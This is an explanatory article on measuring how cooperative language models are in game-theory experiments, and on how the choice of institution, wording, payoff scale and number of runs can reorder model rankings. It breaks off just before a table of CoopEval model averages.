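# Comparing how cooperative language models are when the rules of the game change the ranking

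## What does a cooperation score measure, and what can it hide?

A cooperation score measures how often, or how far, a player in a game gives up private gain to benefit the group. Economists have long calculated such scores for human players. Researchers now do the same for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because companies have begun to use these models as agents that negotiate, trade and share resources on somebody's behalf, often with other agents. Typically, researchers place several copies of one model in a simple game, count the decisions that help the group, repeat this with other models, and rank the models by score. The ranking holds for the rules of that game. Under other rules the scores can change, by much more for some models than for others.

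### The games behind the score

Most of these games are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by defecting (acting for itself alone) whatever the others do, yet all the players do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a prosecutor who holds two bank robbers in separate cells and offers both the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both receive token sentences on a firearms charge. Each robber is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

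Researchers replace the prison terms with points. The values below come from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for language models in social dilemmas. The first number in each pair is the row player's points, and the second is the other player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

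Against a cooperator, defecting earns 3 points instead of 2. Against a defector, it earns 1 instead of 0. So defecting always gains a player one point and takes two from the other player. In some social dilemmas, a player has to reason one step further to see the temptation to defect. An investor may be willing to fund a partner who shares the returns, but the partner always gains by keeping them, and an investor who realizes this won't invest.

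The linear public goods game extends the dilemma to a group and to amounts. Each player receives an endowment of tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a fixed number and divides the result equally among all players, including those who gave nothing:

payoff = endowment − contribution + (multiplier × total contributions) / group size

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses this game with five players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. Each token put into the pool becomes 1.6 tokens, which are split equally, so every player gets 0.32. The giver therefore loses 0.68 tokens, while the group as a whole gains 0.6.

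If nobody contributes, everyone ends the round with 20 tokens. If everyone contributes everything, the pool grows from 100 to 160 and everyone ends with 32. If one player keeps its 20 tokens while the other four give all of theirs, the pool grows from 80 to 128. Each player's share is 25.6, so the player who gave nothing ends with 45.6. If only one player gives everything and the other four give nothing, the giver ends with 6.4 tokens and the others with 26.4 each. In both situations, a player who gives everything ends with 13.6 fewer tokens than if it had kept them. The dilemma exists whenever the multiplier is greater than 1, so that the group gains from each token given, and smaller than the number of players, so that the giver loses.

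### What researchers count

The cooperation rate is the share of decisions that count as cooperative under a stated definition. The prisoner's dilemma has only one cooperative move, so there is little to disagree about. In the public goods game, a player can contribute anything from 0 to 20 tokens, so the researcher has to decide how much counts as cooperative. Seyedin and colleagues count any positive contribution. A model that gives one token in every round therefore has a cooperation rate of 100%, the same as a model that always gives all 20.

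This choice of measure can affect a ranking even when the rules of the game stay the same. In groups made up of copies of one model (self-play), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a higher cooperation rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash (100% versus 96%) but a lower average contribution (10.0 tokens versus 12.0). These figures come from five independent runs for each model, each run being a full game of 20 rounds.

A model's payoff is a separate measure from its contributions. In self-play, the payoff rises with the average contribution, because the tokens each copy puts into the pool go to copies of the same model. The formula gives 27.2 tokens a round for the Gemini groups and 26 for the Claude groups. In games between different models (cross-play), a model's payoff need not rise with its own contributions. The player who gave nothing among four full contributors had a cooperation rate of zero and the highest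 payoff in the group. A benchmark that ranks models by earnings therefore measures something different from one that ranks them by contributions, even if both are called cooperation benchmarks.

### What an institution adds

In his Nobel prize lecture, *Economic Performance through Time* (1993), the economic historian Douglass North defined institutions as "the humanly devised constraints that structure human interaction". He included laws and contracts, but also informal norms and the means of enforcing both, and he compared institutions to the rules of a game whose players are organisations. In experiments, the word has a narrower meaning. An institution is a rule that the researcher adds to a game, such as punishment, reputation, communication, a mediator or a contract. Some papers call it a mechanism. Economists add institutions because most people outside the laboratory face social dilemmas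 along with fines, references and gossip. An experiment that adds one such rule at a time can measure the effect of each.

The classic case is Fehr and Gächter's *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000). In it, 112 students in Zurich played a public goods game in groups of four, with 20 tokens per period and a return of 0.4 to the giver for each token contributed. Everyone played ten periods without punishment and ten with it, though the order varied. In the punishment periods, players saw what each member of the group had contributed and could then assign points to one another. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings from that period. Assigning points cost the punisher from 1 token for one point to 30 for ten.

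On standard assumptions, the new rule should have had no effect, and players should have contributed nothing with or without punishment. A player who cares only about money will not pay to punish anyone in the last period, because there is no future behaviour to influence. The others can foresee this, so the threat of punishment does not deter them in that period. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier period, back to the first.

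Contributions were much higher when players could punish one another. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups after every period, the average contribution was 3.7 tokens without punishment and 11.5 with it. When the groups stayed together, the averages were 7.5 and 17.0. In the last period of the stable groups, 82.5% of players contributed their whole endowment when punishment was available, and 53% of the same people contributed nothing when it wasn't. Most of these students would have looked like free riders to an experimenter who saw only the game without punishment, and nearly all would have looked like cooperators to one who saw only the game with it.

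Punishment increased cooperation, but in the early periods the groups earned less with it than without it, because both the punisher and the punished lose tokens. By the final period, the stable groups were earning roughly 20% more with punishment and the reshuffled groups roughly 10% more.

Allowing punishment also changed some players more than others. Fehr and Gächter found that people who had given nothing in more than half of the periods without punishment raised their contributions by 10 to 12 tokens on average, compared with 7.8 tokens for all players in the reshuffled groups and 9.5 in the stable ones. Some of that difference is expected, because people who start near zero have the most room to rise, and people selected for unusually low scores tend to score higher the next time. Still, the players who looked least cooperative without punishment changed the most when it was allowed,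 and the same can happen with models.

The baseline is the version of a game without the added institution. Each study defines its own, so baseline scores from different papers may describe behaviour under different rules. Fehr and Gächter used ten periods without punishment. Seyedin and colleagues use 20 rounds with no manager to enforce contributions and no messages between players. In *CoopEval* the baseline is a single play, and playing repeatedly with the same partner counts as an institution.

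### How an average can conceal a change of order

Suppose researchers test two models, A and B, in a public goods game, once at baseline and once with punishment. Each combination of model and institution is called a cell, so this study has four. A study that fills every cell has a factorial design. The table shows three possible sets of results, using invented cooperation rates in per cent.

| Version | Model | Baseline | With punishment | Average |
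|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | A | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| | B | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Shrinking gap | A | 54 | 66 | 60 |
| | B | 36 | 64 | 50 |
| Reversal | A | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| | B | 30 | 70 | 50 |

In all three sets of results, model A averages 60% cooperation and model B averages 50%. This ten-point difference is the main effect of the model, which is the difference between the models averaged over all the institutions tested. The main effect of the institution is also the same in each set, with cooperation averaged over the two models rising 20 points, from 45% at baseline to 65% with punishment. A summary that gave only the main effects would be identical for all three sets.

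These cases differ in the model-by-institution interaction, the amount by which an institution's effect differs from one model to another. In the no-interaction case, punishment adds 20 points to both models, so A leads by 10 points under either rule. When the gap shrinks, punishment adds 12 points to A and 28 to B, an interaction of 16 points, and A's lead falls from 18 points to 2. This is called an ordinal interaction because the gap changes size but keeps its sign. In the reversal, punishment adds nothing to A and 40 points to B, so A leads by 30 points at baseline and trails by 10 with punishment. This is called a crossover interaction. *In Search of the Lost Interaction* (Schweizer and Köppel, 2025) uses the term "disordinal interaction" for the same pattern in psychological experiments.

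With two models and two institutions, A's lead at baseline equals its average lead plus half the interaction, and its lead with punishment equals its average lead minus half the interaction. The order therefore reverses only if half the interaction is larger than the average lead. Here the average lead is 10 points, so the interaction has to exceed 20. An interaction of 16 is too small, and one of 40 is more than enough. The further apart two models' averages are, the larger the interaction needed to reverse their order.

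A baseline score on its own would be no safer to rely on than the average. A's baseline lead is 10 points in the no-interaction version, 18 where the gap shrinks and 30 in the reversal. A reader who saw only the baseline scores would be most confident in A in the reversal, where A ends up behind.

The average also depends on which institutions the researchers chose to include. In the no-interaction version, A stays ten points ahead whatever the mix. In the reversal, both models would average 60% on a test with one baseline condition and three conditions that work like punishment. Adding a fourth punishment-like condition would put B ahead, even though neither model's behaviour in any condition had changed.

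A shrinking gap between two models calls for some caution, because it may only reflect the 100% limit on cooperation rates. A model that already cooperates in 95% of decisions can gain at most five percentage points from any institution, while a model at 40% can gain sixty. This limit can bring two models level, but it cannot by itself put the lower one ahead, which is one reason a reversal is more informative than a shrinking gap.

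Rankings sometimes reverse in real data, but not every reversal means much. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, one stable group averaged 10.6 tokens without punishment and 16.4 with it, while another averaged 3.9 and 17.0, which reversed their ranking. With punishment, however, they differed by only 0.6 tokens, and each group had just four people. The two groups had also played the conditions in opposite orders. A statistical test is needed to tell whether a reversal is more than noise.

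*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) gives a larger example with language models, using trade instead of social dilemmas. Chupilkin varied the rules of exchange in artificial markets of four buyers and four sellers, keeping the traders' values and costs fixed. He ran ten markets of five periods for each combination of model and rule, and measured the share of the possible gains from trade that the market achieved. In a call market, where everyone submits a sealed offer and a central procedure matches them, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 100.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 63.8%. In a continuous double auction, where traders arrive one at a time and either accept a standing offer or post their own, Gemini fell to 35.2% and Claude rose to 81.4%. When the traders bargained in random pairs, Gemini led again, with 81.0% to Claude's 33.2%.

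Across Chupilkin's five trading rules, Gemini averages about 69%, third of the four models, although it was the best in the call market and in bargaining and the worst in the double auction. Chupilkin concludes that model and institution should be evaluated as a pair. The experiment is small, with a single schedule of values and costs, and a missed trade is not the same as a selfish act, so the result does not carry over directly to cooperation. The experiment does show that gaps of this size between models can reverse when only the rules differ.

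### One number and many rules

A company that buys a model, or a regulator that reviews one, usually cannot run these experiments. It relies on published cooperation scores, and there are few of those. Tewolde and colleagues checked public leaderboards in April 2026 and, among hundreds of benchmarks, identified only two that concerned settings with several agents. Even if a model has a cooperation score from a baseline game, it will be deployed in a setting with its own rules. A trading platform may fine agents that break agreements, a shared computing cluster may log what each agent uses and show the others, and a firm may give one agent authority over the rest.

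Whether the score is still useful depends on which of the three invented tables is closest to the truth. If there is no interaction, the buyer can choose A and expect the same advantage anywhere. If the gap shrinks, A is still the better choice on a platform with penalties, but a two-point advantage in cooperation may not justify a higher price. If the order reverses, the buyer has picked the model that will cooperate less. In that case, a regulator who required a baseline score of at least 50% would make a similar mistake, approving A and rejecting B even though B cooperates in 70% of decisions under the platform's actual rules and A in 60%. The regulator could not tell from the published score which of the three situations applies. Someone would have to test both models under the rules in question, or under similar enough rules.

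## How stable is a model's baseline score across studies, prompts and repeated runs?

Researchers measure an institution's effect on a model by comparing the model's score under that institution with its baseline score. This comparison only works if the baseline would be roughly the same in another laboratory or on another day. But researchers also choose the baseline's rules, including the number of rounds and players, the names of the moves, the size of the payoffs and the model's goal. These choices can move a model from one end of the cooperation scale to the other. In one study, a model's score differed by 40 percentage points between two conditions with the same description.

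### The same models in two studies

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both appear in CoopEval, the set of tests by Tewolde and colleagues, and in the public goods game of Seyedin and colleagues. In CoopEval's baseline of one-shot games, Claude almost always defects and GPT-4o cooperates about half the time. In the public goods baseline, with no manager and no messages, Claude contributes in 100% of decisions and GPT-4o in 99.7%. GPT-4o therefore looks much more cooperative than Claude in the CoopEval baseline, but almost identical to it in the public goods baseline.

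The goal given to the models probably doesn't explain the gap by itself, because it is much the same in both studies. CoopEval tells each model to maximise its own points, and the prompt in Seyedin and colleagues' appendix tells each agent to maximise its own total earnings. That prompt is an abbreviated version for the game with a manager, so the baseline wording may differ a little, but they don't mention a different goal.

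A player's sacrifice also helps others by a similar amount in both games. For each point or token that a player gives up, the others gain 2 in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma and about 1.9 in the public goods game.

The definition of cooperation explains more. Seyedin and colleagues count any positive contribution as cooperation, and in their baseline Claude gave an average of 10.0 tokens out of 20 and GPT-4o gave 9.95. If they had scored the share of tokens given, both models would have scored about 50%. GPT-4o would then look much the same in the two studies, cooperating in half of its moves in one and giving half of its tokens in the other. That may be a coincidence, since always giving half is different from cooperating half the time. Claude's results would still be far apart, with almost no cooperation in one study and half of its tokens given in the other.

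The number of rounds could account for the rest of Claude's gap. In a one-shot game, nobody can return a favour, but over 20 rounds even a selfish player may contribute in the hope that the others will keep contributing. CoopEval treats repetition as an institution, so in this respect the baseline of Seyedin and colleagues is closer to that institution than to CoopEval's baseline. But the public goods game also has five players instead of two, a prompt that describes it as team production, and contributions of any amount from 0 to 20. A model that tends to compromise can give ten tokens in that game, whereas the prisoner's dilemma has no intermediate option. A researcher could separate these causes by changing one feature at a time, for example by running the public goods game for a single round with the same prompt, then allowing only contributions of 0 or 20.

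### Multiplying the payoffs

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had models play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs were penalties. Two cooperators received 2 penalty points each, and two defectors received 6 each. If only one player defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator 10. The researchers multiplied all four numbers by the same constant, which should make no difference to how the models play. They tested ten values of the constant, from 0.01 to 1,000.

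In standard game theory, multiplying the penalties only changes the units. A player who prefers a penalty of 2 to one of 6 also prefers 0.02 to 0.06, so the best reply to each move and the equilibria stay the same. An agent that cares only about the penalties and does not react to how the numbers look should therefore cooperate equally often at all ten scales. Few experiments on prompts have such a clear prediction. Rewriting the story around a game, for example, may give a model a reason to cooperate less.

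Each of the five models played 40 games against copies of itself at every combination of ten scales and five languages, for a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions. The table gives cooperation rates in per cent for four of the scales, and the range from each model's lowest to highest rate across all ten.

| Model | × 0.01 | × 0.25 | × 2 | × 100 | Range over ten scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
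| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 87.2 | 71.0 | 73.4 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6 | 45.5 | 42.7 | 39.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 64.4 | 63.7 | 66.3 | 24.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 37.1 | 44.4 | 40.7 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 81.5 | 91.0 | 65.4 | 63.6 |

Grok was the least cooperative model at the smallest scale and the most cooperative when the researchers doubled the penalties. It fell to third place at a scale of 100, then returned to first at 1,000 with a score of 86.5%. Gemini and Grok each came first at five of the ten scales. A researcher who tested only one scale, as most do, would not have seen that the ranking changes.

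Some comparisons were stable, with Gemini cooperating more than both Claude and Qwen at every scale. To measure how stable the differences between models were, Han and colleagues broke down the variation among 250 average scores, one for each combination of model, language and scale. Differences between the models' overall averages accounted for 45.4% of the variation. The average effect of scale accounted for 5.8%, while differences in how scale affected each model (the model-by-scale interaction) accounted for 17.9%. The average effect of language accounted for only 1.5%, and the model-by-language interaction for 17.0%.

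When the scale changed, the models' scores mostly didn't change in the same way. The small effect they shared came largely from Grok. Without Grok, the average effect of scale fell to 0.9% of the variation and was no longer statistically significant, although each of the other four models' scores still varied with scale. The five-model average varied by only 15.4 points across the scales, while individual models varied by 24.9 points on average, because some scores rose where others fell.

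The language of the prompt could also change the models' ranking. With the original penalties and English prompts, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated in 86% of decisions and Claude in 44%. With Chinese prompts, GPT-5.4 Nano fell to 49% and Claude rose to 69%. These differences can't be attributed to language alone, because the Chinese and Arabic prompts list penalties but tell the player to maximise a reward. Han and colleagues inherited this inconsistency from the software they used and kept it on purpose. It is safer to treat the five languages as five different prompts.

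Every prompt described the agent as either cooperative or selfish, so none of these scores describes a model without an assigned personality. Qwen cooperated in 7.2% of decisions when the prompt called it cooperative and in 79.8% when the prompt called it selfish. Han and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the prompt described a criminal interrogation, where being cooperative could mean protecting a partner or helping the police. Qwen's overall score of 43.5% is the midpoint of these two rates, and a study that used only one of the two instructions would have placed it near the bottom or the top of the ranking.

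It is still unclear why the scale matters. The effect appears in the opening round, when an agent has received only the instructions and the payoffs. Grok's cooperation in that round varied by 76 points across the scales. The number of decimal places doesn't seem to be the cause, at least for Gemini. Writing the penalties with three decimals instead of two changed its cooperation by about one point, whereas raising the scale from 0.1 to 1 in the same format changed it by 9.6 points. Training data may contain few payoffs below 1, or the story and the personality may influence models more when the penalties look tiny. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

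### Changing the words

Han and colleagues called the two moves Option A and Option B. Many experimenters call them Cooperate and Defect, and those words alone can produce the result. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four open models play 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. When the prompt asked only for the name of a move, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round of all ten runs. The much smaller Llama-3-8B defected in almost every round.

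The researchers then changed the prompt step by step. The three larger models kept cooperating after the researchers removed the game's name, removed the statement that mutual defection is the equilibrium, and rescaled the payoffs. They stopped always cooperating when neutral labels replaced the words Cooperate and Defect. In another 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels, no model cooperated every time in any dilemma. The original scores would have looked like perfect cooperation on a leaderboard, even though they depended on labels that don't affect the payoffs.

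Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that rescaling the payoffs made little difference, while Han and colleagues found that it made a large one. The two teams tested different models, but the labels on the choices may also explain part of the disagreement. A model that picks the word "Cooperate" regardless of the payoffs won't respond when they are rescaled. If the choices are called "Option A" and "Option B", the model can use only the payoffs and the story to choose. This explanation is a guess, because neither team tried every scale with both kinds of label.

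Asking a model to reason before it moves can change its baseline score as much as changing the labels does, and the effect is far larger for some models than others. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measured how far play was from the equilibrium, on a scale from 0, where both players always defect, to 2, where both always cooperate. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning before the move, Llama-3-70B fell from 2.00 to 0.00, Qwen2.5-72B fell to 0.29 and Qwen2.5-32B fell to 0.44. A score of 0.44 corresponds to cooperating in about 22% of rounds if both players cooperate equally often. Llama-3-8B scored 0.04 with or without reasoning.

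Some changes of wording have no effect. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with a probability the researchers set in advance. An equal split of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

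The researchers rewrote the instructions twice without changing the rules. They also ran the original prompt at temperature zero, which removes the deliberate randomness from a model's replies, and tried deleting two phrases that hint at an equal split. The table shows the average total contribution per player, over ten games with a 10% risk of catastrophe and ten with a 90% risk.

| Model | Original prompt | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Temperature zero | Hint deleted |
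|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 | 20.9 | 21.2 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 19.4 | 18.0 | 18.3 | 34.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 31.8 | 20.6 | 35.1 | 40.0 |

Under the two rewordings, the average for every model except Grok moved by one unit or less. The averages for the same four models moved by at most half a unit when Huynh and colleagues replaced loaded phrases such as "climate account" with plain ones. These results are evidence against the idea that any change to a prompt will greatly change the scores. But the stability may come more from this game than from the models, because this game has an obvious number to choose and the prisoner's dilemma does not. Dividing 120 by six players and ten rounds gives 2, and Gemini still arrived at 2 after the hint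 was removed.

Some models' scores still change enough between prompts to alter the ranking. Grok gave far more than any other model with the original prompt, but about the same as Claude with the second rewording. Qwen gave the least of the five with the original prompt and the second most without the hint. Outcomes can also vary when a model's average contribution is stable. Qwen usually gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Six players who do this contribute 108 units, 12 short of the target, and Qwen's groups reached the target in only 2% of the games with the original prompt. How often Qwen's players gave nothing in the last round varied widely between prompts, although its average contribution was nearly the same in both rewordings.

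Huynh and colleagues also tested a selfish goal like the one in CoopEval and the public goods game, by adding a statement to a neutrally worded prompt that only the player's own cash mattered. When the risk of catastrophe was zero, so that contributing could only lose money, the statement reduced Claude's average contribution from 18.0 units to 0.3. When the risk was 10%, Claude still gave 19.8 units with the same statement. Grok gave more than 36 units at both levels of risk. The effect of an instruction to be selfish therefore depends on both the game and the model. This may help explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 defected in CoopEval's one-shot games but contributed in every round of a longer game, even though it had the same goal in both.

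### Two baselines in one paper

Differences in design usually explain some of the disagreement between two studies. A disagreement within the public goods experiments of Seyedin and colleagues is harder to explain, because they measured the same six models twice under what look like identical rules. The Baseline experiment used groups of five copies of one model, with no manager and no communication. A separate experiment compared four levels of communication, including none, again with five copies and no manager. The table shows the cooperation rate in per cent, with the average contribution out of 20 tokens in brackets.

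| Model | Baseline experiment | Communication experiment, no messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 (10.0) | 100 (10.0) |
| GPT-4o | 99.7 (9.95) | 99.5 (9.95) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 (12.0) | 55.5 (5.6) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64 (8.44) | 97 (9.7) |
| Grok 3 | 16 (1.52) | 4.5 (0.4) |
| Qwen Plus | 0 (0.00) | 0 (0.00) |

The scores of Claude, GPT-4o and Qwen hardly changed between the two experiments. Grok's fell by more than two thirds but was low in both. Gemini led DeepSeek by 32 points in the Baseline experiment and trailed it by 41.5 in the communication experiment. If the communication experiment had also added some minor rule, a reader would probably have credited that rule with the reversal.

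Seyedin and colleagues' description of the Baseline experiment suggests that the rules might not have been identical after all. They write that Qwen made 143 explicit promises and broke 13.3% of them, and that Grok sent 657 messages signalling that it would contribute, which would require communication. However, the design table and the appendix both list the Baseline experiment as having no communication, and the caption of the chart with the broken promises describes them as rates across all experiments. Most likely, the promises come from the later experiments and are discussed under the wrong heading. It is also possible that some agents wrote messages when they weren't supposed to, because the required answer format in the printed prompt includes a space for a public message. The paper doesn't include enough information to tell which explanation is correct.

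Because the two baselines disagree, the choice between them affects which model seems to need communication. When agents could send public messages, Gemini cooperated in 99.5% of decisions and DeepSeek in 100%. Compared with the silent condition of the same experiment, messages added 44 percentage points for Gemini and 3 for DeepSeek. Compared with the Baseline experiment, they added 3.5 points for Gemini and 36 for DeepSeek. The silent condition is the better comparison because the authors designed it for that purpose, but its numbers may be no more reliable than the Baseline experiment's.

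### How much evidence is in a run?

The number of runs may be the main reason for the disagreement. Seyedin and colleagues report five runs per condition in their main text but two to five in their appendix, and the percentages fit the lower numbers. Each run has five agents and 20 rounds, or 100 decisions. Five runs would contain 500 decisions, and no whole number out of 500 comes to 99.7%. But 299 out of 300 does, which suggests that the Baseline experiment had three runs. A rate of 55.5% is impossible with 300 or 500 decisions but is exactly 111 out of 200. All the cooperation rates in the communication experiment are multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be with two runs.

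Gemini's 55.5% is an average of two runs, so it could come from two groups that each cooperated about half the time, or from one group at 100% and another at 11%. The paper reports averages without any measure of spread. It warns that differences of a few percentage points need caution, but the gap between Gemini's two baselines is ten times as large.

A sample of 200 or 300 decisions is less informative than its size suggests, because the decisions within a run are not independent. Agents learn what the group contributed in earlier rounds and can react to it. If one agent gives nothing at the start, the others may give less in the next round, and contributions can stay low until the end. Agents also tend to repeat themselves. In Han and colleagues' games, an agent's own previous move predicted its next move more strongly than its partner's previous move did, in all five models. If a group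 settles on giving nothing in round 2, twenty rounds contain little more information than the first few.

If decisions are treated as independent, the difference between Gemini's two scores has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of about 3.7 points. The actual difference of 40.5 points is 11 times as large, which chance would practically never produce. A researcher would then have to draw the absurd conclusion that two conditions with the same rules have very different effects. If the unit is the run, there are only five results to compare, three Baseline and two silent. Even if the conditions were really the same, all three Baseline runs would score higher than both silent runs one time in ten by chance. Han and colleagues avoid this problem by treating whole games as the unit in their statistical tests, as do Huynh and colleagues.

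The number of runs a study needs depends on the model and the prompt, because results barely change between runs for some combinations but vary for others. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos asked only for the name of a move, their three larger models showed no variation over ten runs. When they let the models reason in private first, Qwen2.5-32B averaged 0.84 on the scale from 0 to 2, with a standard deviation of 0.94. That is nearly the largest spread possible for that average, so most runs must have ended close to full defection or full cooperation. A single run of that condition would almost certainly have given a misleading score. Ten runs give a rough idea of how often each outcome occurs.

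Some researchers try to remove this variation by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) instead of drawing one at random according to the tokens' probabilities. Replies to the same prompt may still differ, because providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Computers round after each step, so a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model chooses. A different token can lead to a different move, which then becomes part of the history that every player sees in the next round.

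The averages in these studies barely depended on temperature. In Huynh and colleagues' game, every model's average at temperature zero was within 0.3 units of its result at the normal setting. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also found the same split between their larger models and the small one when they always took the most likely token. However, Huynh and colleagues warn that ten identical games do not prove that a model is deterministic. A single game at temperature zero also shows only how that game went under one wording of one prompt.

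With enough runs, a baseline can be quite repeatable. Han and colleagues repeated four of their payoff scales with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for which the original experiment had 200 games per scale. The cooperation rates differed from the first results by 0.2, 0.2, 1.4 and 3.8 points. This was only one model and one kind of prompt, but the differences are much smaller than the 40-point gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A baseline can also become less repeatable over time, since a provider may update a model without changing its name. Two of the six model names that Han and colleagues used, including one model that they report separately, had no date, so repeating the test under those names a year later might test a different system.

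More runs would have made it possible to distinguish the effects of payoff scale, labels and language from chance. They would not have removed those effects, which come from the prompt and would persist however often a researcher repeated it. The cost of more runs is often modest. In Han and colleagues' study, each model's 2,000 games cost between $3.68 and $67.

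## Does the ranking survive repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts?

CoopEval tests this by having the same six models play the same games with no institution and then with each of five institutions. The models' ranking by earnings changes considerably from one institution to another. It changes most between one form of reputation and contracts, where 12 of the 15 pairs of models swap places. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models are ranked by earnings rather than cooperation, and a small change to the reputation rule can reorder them by itself.

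### Six models and four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before it answers and one that doesn't. They left out the names of the games and gave the moves neutral labels such as A0 and A1, so a model couldn't look cooperative just by favouring the word "cooperate". Instead of picking one move, a model could assign a probability to each, and the researchers' software then used those probabilities to draw a move at random.

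The four games include the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs shown earlier, and a public goods game in which three players each decide whether to contribute one point to a pool that grows by half.

In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a whole number from 2 to 5. If both name the same number, each earns that many points. If they differ, the player who named the lower number earns that number plus 2, and the other earns the lower number minus 2. If both name 5, each earns 5, but a player who switches to 4 earns 6. The other would then do better by naming 3, and the undercutting only stops when both name 2.

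In the trust game, an investor decides whether to put more money into a partner's business, and the partner decides whether to share the returns. The partner doesn't see the investor's choice before deciding. If the investor invests and the partner shares, they earn 10 points each. If the partner keeps the returns instead, the partner earns 20 and the investor earns nothing. If the investor holds back and the partner doesn't share, both earn 4.

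Every combination of models, including copies of the same model, played each game three times under each set of rules except reputation. The whole experiment produced more than 50,000 decisions.

### How each institution works

Under repetition, the same players meet again. The researchers told the models that there was an 80% chance of another round after each one, and showed them the moves from the last three rounds. In fact, the researchers always ran 15 rounds and gave each round 80% of the weight of the one before. This approximates the average result of a game that stops at random, with less noise.

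Under reputation, players change partners at random every round and see some of their new partner's history. Tewolde and colleagues tried two versions. Reputation− shows the partner's own recent games. Reputation+ also shows what the partner's earlier opponents had done before meeting it, what their opponents had done, and so on. The extra detail can matter because a player who sees only that a partner defected last round can't tell whether it was exploiting a cooperator or punishing a known defector.

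A mediator is a third party that makes the move for any player who delegates to it. The players choose one in three steps:

1. Each player proposes a mediator by stating which move it will make for each possible number of delegating players.
2. The players vote, approving as many proposals as they like. The proposal with the most approvals wins, and a random draw settles ties.
3. Each player sees the winning mediator and either delegates or makes its own move.

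In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. If one player delegates to this mediator, the other earns 2 points by delegating too and at most 1 by acting alone.

Contracts begin with the same kind of proposal and vote, but each proposal attaches payments to moves. The winning contract takes effect only if every player signs it. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which anyone who cooperates receives 2 points from the other. Whatever the other player does, cooperating now earns 2 points and defecting earns 1.

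These two institutions therefore test how well models design and judge rules, as well as how they play. One model's proposal can help or hurt the other players too. Tewolde and colleagues found that delegating to the proposed mediator was a stable choice for everyone in 80–89% of cases in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. The rate was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games, where GPT-4o's proposals were especially likely to fail.

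### What the theorem guarantees

CoopEval includes a theorem about what these institutions make possible. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. A subgame perfect equilibrium must also meet this condition from every later point in the game, which rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out.

The theorem covers any outcome that every player prefers to one of the game's Nash equilibria, as when all players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. With a mediator or a contract, players can achieve that outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. They can also do so with repetition or Reputation+ if another round is likely enough.

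The proof for repetition uses grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting for good. With an 80% chance of another round, the prisoner's dilemma lasts five rounds on average, so two players who follow the strategy expect 10 points each. A player who defects at the start earns 3 points in that round and then expects 4 more from mutual defection, for a total of 7. In this game, the strategy can sustain cooperation whenever the chance of another round is at least 50%.

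For Reputation−, the guarantee covers only a Nash equilibrium. When players see a limited number of past rounds, as they did in the experiment, the guarantee for repetition and Reputation+ also covers only a Nash equilibrium, and it holds only if players see enough of those rounds.

Even where the theorem applies, universal defection remains an equilibrium alongside cooperation under all of these institutions, and the theorem does not predict which equilibrium a group of language models will reach. It also gives no reason to expect one institution to work better than another in practice, except that its guarantee for Reputation− is weaker. In the experiment, Reputation− nevertheless did better than Reputation+.

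### The order of the models

To combine the four games, Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is what players earn when everyone defects and 1 is what they earn when everyone cooperates. The table shows each model's average, with its rank in brackets.

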